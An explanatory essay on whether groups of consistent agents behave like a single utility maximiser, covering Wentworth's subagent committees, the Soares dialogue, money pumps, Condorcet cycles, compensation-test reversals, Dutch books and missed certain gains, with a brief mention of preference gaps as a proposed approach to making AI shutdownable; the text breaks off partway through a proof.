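# Preference cycles and missed certain gains when agents' preferences are combined

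## Preferences, trades and the dispute about markets

Economists and decision theorists often treat a group of people, such as a market or a committee, as a single chooser. We can then ask whether the group's choices are consistent in the way a sensible person's would be. An aggregate here is a group that an outsider knows only by the trades it accepts and refuses. Its choices can go wrong in two ways. Its preferences may form a cycle, in which case a trader can lead it through a series of trades back to where it started and take a small profit on each one. Or it may refuse a pair of trades that together would have left it strictly richer.

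In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), claimed that groups of consistent individuals waste nothing and still do not behave like a single consistent individual. He later settled on a weaker claim, that such groups avoid preference cycles but are prone to missing gains that are certain. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, answered that capable members would find some way to take those gains, and that the group would then behave like a single consistent individual after all. The dispute depends on a few definitions from decision theory, especially the difference between a tie and a gap.

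### Ties and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference using one relation, A ≼ B, which means that the chooser considers B at least as preferable as A. The chooser strictly prefers B if A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, and is indifferent if both hold. The chooser is usually a person, but the encyclopedia's entry on preferences also allows for a collective.

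These comparisons form an ordering if they meet two further conditions, transitivity and completeness. Transitivity requires that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. It rules out preference cycles, in which the chooser prefers each option to the one before and the first to the last. Completeness requires that for every pair of options, A ≼ B or B ≼ A, or both. A chooser who violates completeness has a gap, which is a pair of options that she neither ranks nor counts as equally good.

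Gaps in preferences are common and often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Her ranking is merely unfinished, whereas the gaps that matter for markets are settled, meaning that the chooser has considered both options and will not switch from either to the other.

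Wentworth's example is a pizza eater who likes any topping better than plain cheese and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best of all. Holding pepperoni, the eater will not swap it for mushroom; holding mushroom, the eater will not swap it for pepperoni. An indifferent eater would swap in either direction so long as the swap cost nothing. This eater has no preference, and Wentworth reads "no preference" as "keep what you have". (The reading is a decision on his part. A chooser with a gap could also toss a coin, or look ahead to what each option might lead to, and some of the later argument turns on that freedom.)

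Two ordinary people with clear preferences can produce this behaviour together. Suppose they form a committee that orders pizza and changes the order only when both agree. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The pepperoni lover will refuse a switch from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom lover will refuse the reverse.

A chooser may decline to trade because of either a gap or a tie, and an outsider can tell which by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose an eater who holds a mushroom pizza and is indifferent between mushroom and pepperoni is offered a pepperoni pizza with a little extra pepperoni. The eater accepts, because the extra pepperoni makes that pizza better than the mushroom one. The committee still refuses, because the mushroom lover gains nothing from extra pepperoni. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Wlodek Rabinowicz,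 discussing the philosopher Ruth Chang, describes how she uses it to show that two very different things, neither better than the other, need not be equal in value.

### What a utility function records

A utility function gives every option a number, and the chooser prefers whichever option has the higher number. Over a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

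One possible way to handle a gap in preferences is to give both options the same number. This works for Wentworth's four pizzas, with 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and 2 for both toppings. As long as the chooser is not required to swap between options with equal numbers, the four pizzas alone do not rule out a utility function.

The patch fails when the pizza with extra pepperoni is added. The committee has no preference between mushroom and either pepperoni or extra pepperoni, so all three need the same number. Yet the committee will always trade pepperoni for extra pepperoni. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) call this pattern strong incompleteness, where the chooser prefers B to A and has no preference between a third option C and either of them. They argue that if the pattern never occurs, options the system has no preference between can be given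 equal numbers, and the system counts as a utility maximiser.

If all one knows is how a person ranks the options, any utility numbers in the same order represent that ranking equally well. Choices among lotteries narrow down which numbers fit. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, and the formula u′ = 4u + 1 converts the first into the second. In general, any u′ = au + b with a positive represents the same preferences as u, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

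This freedom causes trouble when two people's utilities are added, because nothing in Alice's or Bob's choices ties her unit to his. If a change adds 1 to Alice's utility and takes 2 from Bob's, the total falls by 1. Multiplying all of Alice's numbers by 3 leaves her choices the same, but the same change now raises the total by 1. A group therefore cannot pick the option with the highest total until it settles an exchange rate between its members, and that rate cannot be derived from their utility functions.

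Economists often use a standard that needs no exchange rate, the Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. A group under the veto rule accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off. The pizza committee works this way, and a market does too in Wentworth's model, since no trader has to accept a deal she dislikes. But if a change helps Alice and hurts Bob, the veto rule blocks both that change and its opposite. A veto group therefore has a gap in its preferences wherever its members' interests conflict.

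### The coherence argument, and a question about groups

The usual argument for modelling a capable system as a utility maximiser is that a system that wastes no resources must act as if it maximises a utility function. If no utility function fits its choices, the argument goes, some series of offers would leave it with less than it could have had.

In an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which appears in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. She takes a taxi for each leg and ends up where she started, having paid three fares. A series of trades like this, in which the chooser accepts each trade willingly but ends up with strictly less, is a money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, set out the argument at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), with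 a view to what very advanced AI might be like.

The taxi story is an argument against cyclic preferences, but not against gaps in preferences. Nobody can lead the pizza committee through a cycle of trades and collect money from it. A system that can't be pumped for money in this way is weakly efficient, in the terms that Wentworth and Soares later used. To conclude that it has a utility function, one also needs the premise that it never passes up a certain gain, which makes it strongly efficient. Many statements of the argument treat these two conditions as one. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, collects several such statements and denies them.

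The argument also depends on specifying the options in advance. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that rates that exact history above every other. Saying that an agent "acts as if it maximises utility" is therefore informative only once the options are defined as something specific, such as quantities of goods. Wentworth and Soares later disagreed about what the right options are for a market.

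Now suppose that every member of a group is a utility maximiser. Is the group one too?

Wentworth came to this question through finance, as he explained in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Economists hold that it is very hard to extract money from financial markets, and the coherence argument implies that a system nobody can extract money from maximises expected utility. Wentworth therefore looked for the market's utility function, but found a result that economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent. A representative agent is a single utility maximiser whose choices match those of the whole market, and he concluded that even an ideal market need not have one.

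His reason was path dependence, meaning that the trades a market will accept now depend on the trades that came before. For example, traders might together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, then hold 150 of each after some trading. Depending on the path they took, they might end up willing to swap two shares of one company for one of the other, or only one for one. If the trading has enriched people who favour Apple, the market's preferences shift towards Apple, but an outsider who sees only the totals cannot tell. Wentworth had no numerical example ready when the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked for one. In his view, if real markets resist money pumps and still lack a utility function, the theory of ideal agents needs revising.

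### From *Why Subagents?* to *Why Not Subagents?*

The 2019 essay had already made the repair he had in mind. Wentworth argued there that gaps in preferences are not a defect, because a system with gaps but no cycles need not throw anything away. He added a converse to the committee example, which is that for any preferences without cycles over finitely many options, some committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto, would choose the same way. The pizza eater's preferences need a committee of two, and more complicated preferences may need more members. He proposed that committees replace single maximisers as the default model of systems under competitive or evolutionary pressure, and guessed that they would fit human minds better.

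Wentworth later debated the matter in public with Yudkowsky, and he and Soares continued the conversation the next morning. In March 2023, more than a year afterwards, Soares published an account in the form of a dialogue between "J" and "N", which is the best-known statement of the dispute. Soares merged the two conversations, stylised them, wrote both parts in his own voice and made up J's concrete examples. When Soares asked him, Wentworth said that at no point did he think the dialogue importantly misrepresented his views. The dialogue is therefore a reliable source for what each man believed, but less reliable for who said what to whom, and Soares is responsible for the sums in J's examples.

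By the time of the dialogue, Wentworth's position had shifted. J no longer maintains that a market wastes nothing. He grants that it passes up certain gains and argues that this is normal, because competition weeds out systems that others can pump and no comparable pressure weeds out systems that miss certain gains. Soares concedes that resistance to pumping does not guarantee a utility function, and that many existing systems are bad at taking certain gains. But he denies that the failure survives among capable agents. He says they would pay one another on the side, agree in advance to let particular trades through, or reason in a way that needs neither. In a comment on the published dialogue, Wentworth accepted this at least for markets of fairly intelligent agents, but said he was unsure how far it applied to weaker ones.

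People working on AI cared because the utility maximiser was a standard model of a very capable machine, and a committee of subagents would be a different thing to predict and control. Preference gaps also looked useful, since Thornley had proposed them as a way to approach the shutdown problem (how to build a capable AI that lets people switch it off). His proposal would be harder to make work if capable systems tend to close their own gaps.

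Thornley's proposal, an entry in the AI Alignment Awards contest, brought Wentworth back to the subject. In June 2023 he and Lorell published *Why Not Subagents?*, which reprints the opening of the 2019 essay and then retracts it: "Nate convinced me that it's wrong". They argue that members of a veto group can gain by signing a contract before any offers arrive, and that such contracts fill in the group's missing preferences. They present this as an intuitive sketch, list several places where it might fail, and hope somebody else will make it rigorous. Thornley replied almost at once that the argument covers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto, and that a chooser who looks ahead can avoid the loss while keeping its preferences incomplete.

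## When a group's preferences run in a circle

Nobody can lead the two-person pizza committee in a circle, because either member can block a change. Three people who decide by majority vote have no such protection. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share one pizza and rank three toppings like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | pepperoni | mushroom | olives |
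| Bob | mushroom | olives | pepperoni |
| Carol | olives | pepperoni | mushroom |

Each of these rankings is complete and transitive. But Alice and Carol prefer pepperoni to mushroom, Alice and Bob prefer mushroom to olives, and Bob and Carol prefer olives to pepperoni. So by majority vote, pepperoni beats mushroom, mushroom beats olives, and olives beat pepperoni. Political scientists call this Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

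A pizzeria can make money from this cycle. Suppose it charges 30 cents for each change of order, 10 cents from each member, and moving up one place in a member's own ranking is worth a dollar to that member. The committee has ordered pepperoni. The pizzeria offers olives, and Bob and Carol vote yes. It offers mushroom, and Alice and Bob vote yes. It offers pepperoni again, and Alice and Carol vote yes. The committee now has the pizza it began with and 90 cents less. Each member gained a dollar's worth from each of two changes, lost two dollars' worth from the other, and paid 30 cents in fees. If the members keep voting on each offer without considering what comes next, the pizzeria can repeat the cycle until their money runs out.

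Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) gives a real example from the US Congress, which was considering proposals for federal aid to schools. Congress could give no aid, aid public schools only, or aid both public and parochial (church-run) schools. Three blocs of similar size would be enough to produce a cycle. The first prefers no aid, then aid to public schools only, then aid to both. The second prefers aid to public schools only, then aid to both, then no aid. The third prefers aid to both, then no aid, then aid to public schools only. No aid then beats aid to public schools only, which beats aid to both, which beats no aid, each time by two blocs to one.

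The problem in these examples comes from the rule, not the voters. The rule lets any two members impose a loss on the third, and a different pair does so each time.

### The compensation test

A veto stops this, but the economist Montesano points out that a comparison based on unanimity leaves society's ranking incomplete. This embarrassed economists in the 1930s. HET Website's *The Paretian System*, a history of the subject, recounts how Lionel Robbins argued that no science could weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Roy Harrod objected that, on this view, an economist could not even recommend repealing the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain, because repeal hurt landowners.

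Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes the test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 to fill the gap. A change counts as an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should get any money was a political question on which economists had no special authority. In terms of goods, Y beats X if Y's goods could be redistributed so that everyone is at least as well off as in X and someone is better off.

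This test can give contradictory results with only two people and two goods. Suppose Alice and Bob each get utility √p + √m from p peppers and m mushrooms.

- In X, Alice has 2 peppers and Bob has 1 mushroom. Her utility is √2, about 1.41, and his is 1.
- In Y, Alice has 1 pepper and Bob has 2 mushrooms. Her utility is 1 and his is about 1.41.

Y beats X, because one could split Y's goods by giving Bob 1 mushroom and Alice the other mushroom and the pepper. Bob's utility would be 1, as in X, and Alice's would be 2. But X also beats Y, because one could split X's goods by giving Alice 1 pepper and Bob the other pepper and the mushroom. Alice's utility would be 1, as in Y, and Bob's would be 2.

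A group that switched whenever the test favoured switching would be as easy to pump as the majority committee. Suppose an outsider takes a tenth of a pepper from Alice at each switch. The test still approves switching to Y and back, since the hypothetical gains are far larger than the amount taken, and the group ends up with 1.8 peppers and 1 mushroom instead of 2 and 1. The cycle is possible because the winners never actually compensate the losers, so Alice is worse off in Y even though Bob could have compensated her.

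Alice and Bob both like variety, but neither has any at X or Y, so they ought to have traded already. For this pair, if they had traded until no further swap could help one without hurting the other, neither set of goods would beat the other. Peppers and mushrooms enter both utilities in the same way, so 2 peppers and 1 mushroom can produce exactly the same combinations of utilities as 1 pepper and 2 mushrooms.

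The reversal returns when their tastes differ. Suppose Alice's utility is 2p + m and Bob's is p + 2m, so she cares more about peppers and he cares more about mushrooms.

| | Alice holds | Bob holds | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 pepper | 1 pepper, 1 mushroom | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 pepper, 1 mushroom | 1 mushroom | 3 | 2 |

Alice and Bob cannot make a mutually beneficial swap in either allocation. In X, Alice has no mushrooms to offer for Bob's pepper, and in Y, Bob has no peppers to offer for Alice's mushroom. Yet redividing Y's goods could give Alice the pepper and Bob both mushrooms, for utilities of 2 and 4, which beats X. Redividing X's goods could give Alice both peppers and Bob the mushroom, for utilities of 4 and 2, which beats Y.

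Tibor Scitovsky found this kind of reversal in 1941, using a diagram of two people, two goods and two allocations that were both efficient in this sense. He called it an "absurd result" and proposed testing in both directions, so that Y is better than X only if Y beats X and X does not beat Y. This removes the two-step reversal, but Gorman (1955) showed in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* that the repaired test is intransitive.

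In 1950, Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter fix, under which Y is better than X only if, for every possible division of X's goods, some division of Y's goods would improve on it. This ranking cannot cycle, but it again leaves some pairs of situations unranked. In the example with different tastes, X's goods could give Alice a utility of up to 5 and Y's only up to 4, while X's could give Bob up to 4 and Y's up to 5, so neither situation is better. Each attempt to avoid cycles without comparing people's utilities restores some of the gaps that Kaldor and Hicks wanted to remove.

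Measuring the gains in money does not solve the problem either. Feldman describes a 1974 example by Robin Boadway that adds up what each person would pay for a change, counting losses as negative. The sum can be positive both for a move between two efficient divisions of the same goods and for the move back. The method is safe in special cases, such as when there is only one good or when relative prices stay the same. Cost-benefit studies normally assume constant relative prices. According to *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, lawyers and philosophers have used the reversals to question cost-benefit analysis as a whole.

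### What a veto protects, and what it leaves exposed

If the gainers did pay, each move would be a Pareto improvement, and Pareto improvements cannot run in a circle. The proof is short. Suppose a veto group's preferences ran from A to B to C and back to A, with each step a Pareto improvement. No member's utility falls at any step, and each member's utility at the end is the same as at the start, because the option is the same. So no member's utility can have risen at any step either. But each step was supposed to help someone, which is a contradiction. The argument works for any number of members and any number of steps, and it never compares one member's utility with another's. (Wentworth's claim about what vetoing committees can represent is the converse.)

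The proof is about allocations (who holds what). An outsider may see only the group's total holdings, which can shrink even if nobody vetoes a trade. Suppose Alice has a mushroom that is worth 1 pepper to her, and Bob would trade up to 10 peppers for it. They haven't traded, perhaps because they have never met. An outsider buys the mushroom from Alice for 2 peppers, sells it to Bob for 9, and keeps 7.

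Alice and Bob are each better off by the equivalent of 1 pepper, so their preferences over allocations contain no cycle. But as a group, they have the same number of mushrooms as before and 7 fewer peppers. If a single person sold a mushroom for 2 peppers and then bought it back for 9, we would call the pair of trades a money pump.

This can happen only if the group has left some internal trades undone. Suppose that no re-division of the goods its members hold would help anyone without hurting someone else, and that every member always wants more of every good. If any member can veto a trade that hurts her, then however many trades outsiders offer, the group cannot end up with less of some good and no more of any other.

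If it did, every member would be at least as well off as at the start, since nobody accepted a step that hurt her. Giving the missing goods to Alice would then make her better off than at the start and leave nobody else worse off. The group would again hold its original goods, divided in a new way. So the members could have helped Alice at the start without hurting anyone, which means they had not exhausted their internal trades.

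Allocation X in the square-root example shows how much an outsider can take when this condition fails. Alice has 2 peppers, and she would give up 1½ of them for half a mushroom, because √½ + √½ = √2. Bob has 1 mushroom, and he would give up three-quarters of it for a quarter of a pepper, because √¼ + √¼ = 1. The outsider leaves with 1¼ peppers and a quarter of a mushroom, and neither Alice nor Bob is worse off. If the outsider gave each of them slightly more, both would be better off than before. The French economist Maurice Allais called the room for improvement in such an allocation its distributable surplus, which the members can share among themselves or an outsider can take.

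Others can also pump a group that misses gains its members could make by trading with one another. A middleman has the same motive to find Alice and Bob as a trader has to find someone with cyclic preferences. This weakens Wentworth's argument that competition weeds out only the systems that others can pump. Missed gains and cyclic preferences are therefore less separate than the definitions of weak and strong efficiency suggest.

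However, the middleman can profit only until Alice and Bob value a mushroom equally, whereas a majority committee can go on paying forever. The argument also covers only gains from goods the members already hold. A group may have made every worthwhile trade among its members and still refuse two outside offers that together would make it richer.

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth allowed the traders in a market to trade among themselves in response to an outside offer, which would let them close gaps like the one between Alice and Bob. Economists usually get the same result by assuming that markets have no arbitrage (riskless profit from price differences). Nau and McCardle (1991) argue that, where people can trade using money, having no arbitrage amounts to maximising expected utility for one person and to competitive equilibrium for an exchange economy. This fits Wentworth's original worry,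 since the same principle gives a person a utility function but gives a market only prices at which nobody wants to trade further.

### Dutch books and the price of having only one bookmaker

A Dutch book is a series of bets or trades that guarantees a loss. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets rule out Dutch books even for consumers with quite strange preferences. Their theorem is about individual consumers, but a consumer whose tastes change over time is a bit like a group whose members take turns deciding and have no vetoes.

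Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes a consumer who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Her utility from each day is the logarithm of what she consumes that day. Today she gives each later day half the weight of today, so she cares equally about tomorrow and the day after. When tomorrow comes, she will give the last day half the weight of the current day, but she doesn't foresee this change. A trader who faces no rivals first charges her to even out her consumption over the two later days, and then charges her again to shift some consumption back to the earlier day.

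| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With only one trader, the consumer ends up with less on every day, although she was willing to make each trade. When traders compete, she makes the same two mistakes but loses nothing, because a trader who tried to keep a margin would lose the consumer's business to a rival offering slightly better terms. Units on different days therefore exchange one for one, and she gets back what she gave up. A consumer who foresaw her own change of mind would be safe even from the single trader.

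Laibson and Yariv's theorem allows any beliefs about one's own future behaviour, but it assumes that preferences are time-separable, meaning that each period's consumption adds separately to utility. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a different condition that also prevents the consumer from impoverishing herself. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make Dutch books plausible, but only when people misjudge what they will do later.

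Competition does not guarantee a good result, either. Laibson's slides include a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and trades her way in a competitive market to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6 units, so nobody has pumped her. But by the standards she holds on each of the three days, she is worse off than if she had never traded. Her earlier self dislikes how little is left for the last day, and her later selves simply have less to enjoy or look forward to. The proof about vetoes doesn't help her, because tomorrow's self can undo today's plan without today's consent. (Groups whose members discount the future at different rates can reverse themselves over time as well.)

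The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz used a puzzle about hats to study a group of people. In *Four brides for twelve brothers*, Bovens (2006) offered a similarly structured story as proof that one could make a Dutch book against a group of fully rational players. The two later withdrew that claim in *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2011), which calls the Dutch book "spurious". The reason it fails helps explain when a real one would succeed.

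Three people each put on a hat in the dark. Each hat is black or white, decided by a fair coin toss. When the lights come on, each person will see the other two hats but not her own. They share a purse, all want it to grow, and agree on the probabilities, but each can bet from it on her own. Six of the eight equally likely combinations include both colours, so in the dark they all assign a probability of 3/4 that the hats are not all the same colour.

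A bookmaker sells them a bet on that proposition for $3. The bet pays $4 if the proposition is true, so the price is fair. After the lights come on, he offers to buy the same bet from any one of them for $2. Whatever the colours, at least one person sees two matching hats. Her own hat is equally likely to match them or not, so she puts the proposition's probability at 1/2 and considers $2 a fair price. If she sells, the two $4 payments cancel out and the group loses $1 for certain.

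But Alice should not volunteer to sell if she sees two matching hats and expects the others to sell when they see the same. If all three hats match, the others will see matching hats too, so the group will sell the bet and gain $2 whether or not she volunteers. If her hat is the odd one out, the others will see both colours and refuse, so the bet will be sold only if she volunteers, and selling it would cost the group $2. Holding back therefore gives the group an even chance of gaining $2 or nothing, worth $1 on average, whereas volunteering gives it an even chance of gaining or losing $2, worth nothing on average. So the plan "sell if you see matching hats" is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that no player could improve on by changing hers alone.

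Everyone always offering to sell is an equilibrium, because then no single person's choice makes a difference. But it is fragile. If the others might forget to volunteer, a person who can see both colours would be foolish to offer a bet she knows will lose. Everyone holding back is also an equilibrium, and it survives such lapses. The bookmaker therefore cannot count on finding a seller, and without one he has no guaranteed profit.

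Bovens and Rabinowicz also ask how far members of a group should defer to what one of them will later believe. A person can reasonably trust her own future opinion, since she will normally know everything she knows now and perhaps more. The hat wearers know in advance that one of them will put the probability at 1/2, but they are still right to say 3/4, because that person will not have seen everything the others have. Bovens and Rabinowicz would require a member to defer only to someone in the group who shares her starting probabilities, reasons well and has all the evidence that the other such members have.

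The Dutch book does work when only one member would be willing to take the second bet. For example, a husband and wife with a joint bank account might disagree about a bet that pays $10 if it wins. He thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and she thinks 20 per cent, so it is worth $8 to him and $2 to her. A bookmaker sells it to him for $7 and buys it back from her for $3. Each expects their own trade to gain the account $1 on average, but together the trades lose it $4 whether or not the bet wins. The mushroom middleman profits in the same way, but from a difference in taste rather than a disagreement about the odds. The bookmaker still profits if each spouse knows exactly what the other thinks, so long as neither changes their mind.

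The couple lose money only because they deal with a single bookmaker and either of them can spend from the account alone. Laibson and Yariv's consumers, who trade in competitive markets, do not face both conditions. A single bookmaker can quote the couple one price for buying and another for selling. If several bookmakers competed for their business, the two prices would come together, and he would buy the bet for the same amount that she sold it for. A veto would also protect them, because she would refuse to let him spend $7 on something she thinks is worth $2, and he would refuse to let her sell for $3 something he thinks is worth $8.

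## Passing up a certain gain

A veto keeps outsiders from leading a group through a cycle of trades, but it can also make the group turn down free goods. In Soares's dialogue, J describes a system that holds peppers and mushrooms and is offered two trades: it can give a mushroom for a pepper, and it can give a pepper for two mushrooms. Taking both leaves it with the same number of peppers and one more mushroom. A system that refuses both has passed up a certain gain, meaning a set of available trades that together leave the chooser with more of some good and less of none, whatever happens.

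A person with a fixed exchange rate between the two goods could not refuse both offers. If she values a mushroom at r peppers, she refuses the first offer only if r is at least 1, and the second only if r is at most ½. But two people with different rates can easily refuse both. Suppose Alice and Bob share a larder and each can veto a trade. Alice's utility is p + 3m and Bob's is 3p + m, where p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms in the larder.

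| | Change in the larder | Change in Alice's utility | Change in Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trade | +1 pepper, −1 mushroom | −2 | +2 |
| Second trade | −1 pepper, +2 mushrooms | +5 | −1 |
| Both trades | +1 mushroom | +3 | +1 |

Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second, although both want the extra mushroom. Their joint preferences contain no cycle, so the pair is weakly efficient, but it is not strongly efficient.

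### The position after the first trade

The definition needs some care, because even a single person with a complete ranking might refuse each trade on its own. Suppose Carol uses one pepper and one mushroom for each skewer, and has 10 of each ingredient. She cares mostly about the number of skewers and only slightly about leftovers. The first trade alone would leave her with 11 peppers and 9 mushrooms, and the second alone with 9 peppers and 12 mushrooms. She would turn down both, because either would leave her with enough for only 9 skewers. But if she had already made the first trade, she would make the second, which would give her 10 skewers and a spare mushroom.

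So the chooser should judge the second trade from the position the first would create. She starts at A, would move to C after the first trade, and would reach B after both. Since B has strictly more than A, she prefers B to A. If her ranking is complete and she refuses to move from A to C, she must consider A at least as good as C. She therefore prefers B to C and will accept the move from C to B.

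A chooser who prefers B to A but would refuse both moves must have no preference between C and either A or B. If she preferred A to C, she would also prefer B to C and accept the second move. If she preferred C to B, she would also prefer C to A and accept the first. Her preferences are therefore strongly incomplete.

Carol can still miss the extra mushroom if she judges every offer only by its immediate result, because she will refuse the first trade and never reach C. Her mistake is short-sightedness, not a gap in her preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that trading down to a mushroom pizza first can be worthwhile if many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones. A complete ranking therefore does not guarantee strong efficiency unless the chooser also looks ahead.

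### Representing gaps with a committee

A system can miss gains because of gaps in its preferences even when those preferences are transitive and have no cycles. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth draws an arrow from one option to another when the system prefers the second, and counts the system as preferring B to A whenever a path of arrows leads from A to B. This makes its preferences transitive by definition. He then argues that a committee with vetoes can match any such preferences if there are finitely many options and no cycles.

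To see why, we first list the options so that a preferred option always comes later. This is possible because, without cycles, some option has no arrow leading into it. We put that option first, remove it, and repeat with the rest. An option's place in the list can then serve as its utility for one committee member, who will never veto a change that the system prefers.

One such member is not enough if the system has gaps, because she ranks every pair of options. Suppose the system has no preference between X and Y. Adding an arrow from X to Y cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would need a path from Y back to X, and the system would then already prefer X to Y. So there is a list that puts Y after X and, by the same reasoning, another that puts X after Y. If the committee has a member for each of these lists, and two more members for every other gap, then every member approves every change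 the system prefers. For each gap, one member vetoes the move in one direction and another vetoes the move back.

This method often produces more members than necessary. Mathematicians call the smallest number that will do the order dimension of the preferences. For the four pizzas in Wentworth's example, it is 2, and the pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover are enough:

| | Pepperoni lover's utility | Mushroom lover's utility |
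|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Moving from cheese to any other pizza lowers neither number, and the same is true of adding the missing topping to a pepperoni or mushroom pizza. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom lowers the first number, and the reverse swap lowers the second. A single member could not refuse both swaps, because she approves any change that does not lower her utility, and for any two pizzas at least one direction of the swap meets that condition.

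For the same reason, order dimension 1 means a complete ranking. A committee of one has no gaps, and a system without gaps needs only one member. (The original definition, by Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller, counts rankings in which no two options tie. *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (2022) counts utility functions instead, which can give two options the same number.)

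Some preferences need larger committees. Suppose a system always prefers a pizza with an added topping, but will not give up any topping it has. With pepperoni, mushroom and olives available, it needs three members. It has no preference between a mushroom pizza and one with pepperoni and olives, so some member must prefer the mushroom pizza. That member cannot also prefer a pepperoni pizza to one with mushroom and olives. If she did, she would rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives, which she ranks at least as high as pepperoni alone. She would also rank pepperoni alone above mushroom with olives, which she ranks at least as high as mushroom alone, so her ranking would be circular. The same argument applies to any two of the three toppings, so the committee needs a different member for each topping.

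Much of this was known long before 2019. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) uses the term "multi-utility representation" for a family of functions that all rank one option at least as high as another exactly when the chooser considers it at least as good. Wentworth described a "weak utility function", which gives the preferred option the higher number whenever there is a preference but may rank two options in any order when there is a gap between them. He thought such functions had no established name, but the paper gives order theorists' term, "order-preserving". Wentworth thought a weak utility function described a committee poorly, because it represents a gap as a preference that nobody has discovered yet.

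In 2019 Wentworth also called it a "wide-open problem" whether the committee result could be extended to choices under uncertainty. Economists had already solved part of it. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) credits Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok with a version for lotteries. Their 2004 theorem drops completeness from the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. The chooser is then represented by a set of expected-utility maximisers, possibly infinitely many, and prefers one lottery to another only when they all agree. However, the theorem still assumes the other conditions, whereas Wentworth hoped to derive the result from the fact that nobody can exploit the system. He also wanted it to cover systems with path dependence, such as markets in which wealth changes hands.

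### Whether the veto does all the work

One commenter on the essay worked through several examples and concluded that its results came entirely from the requirement of unanimity, not from the subagents. The majority committee with three pizza toppings supports this, since its members are all utility maximisers and its preferences still form a cycle. The commenter argued that if subagents could combine their views by any rule, they could produce practically any pattern of preferences. Knowing that a mind contains subagents would then be of very little help in predicting what it will choose.

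Caring about several things does not create a gap either. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between objectives. A shopper who cares about both apples and oranges might be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, and might be able to rank every other basket too. She would then have two objectives but no gaps, because she can trade one off against the other. The pizza committee has gaps because its rule does not let a gain for one member make up for a loss to the other.

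Wentworth agreed that the result depends mostly on how the subagents interact. But he said that a system can behave like a unanimous committee without looking like one. In a market, for example, every trader can veto a change to her own holdings and does not care what happens to anyone else's. This is a good reason to study vetoes in markets, but it gives less support for expecting them in minds, where one part may be able to overrule another.

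Another commenter worried that the result was too easy to satisfy, and that people who describe minds as collections of subagents mean more than that those minds have incomplete preferences. Wentworth replied that avoiding cycles is demanding, because most possible patterns of behaviour contain them. He accepted that behaving like a committee is different from containing one, but conjectured that evolution would favour real subagents, because random changes to such a design would at least never make it waste resources, whereas changes to most other designs would. The shared larder example weakens this conjecture, because a committee with vetoes will not lose resources by trading in a cycle but can still end up with fewer mushrooms than a rival that takes both trades.

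### When a single utility function fits

Wentworth and Lorell show that a system has a utility function if and only if its preferences are not strongly incomplete. One half of the proof generalises the point about extra pepperoni. If C is unranked against both A and B, a utility function must give all three the same number, which is impossible if the system prefers B to A.

For the other half, suppose there are finitely many options and a system's preferences are transitive, have no cycles and are never strongly incomplete. The proof, which is a little shorter here than in the original, sorts the options into ranked classes.

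1. If the system has no preference between A and C, or between C and B, then it has none between A and B. Otherwise C would be unranked against two options that the system does rank, which is strong incompleteness.
2. The options therefore fall into separate classes. The system has no preference between two options in the same class, and always has a preference between two options in different classes.
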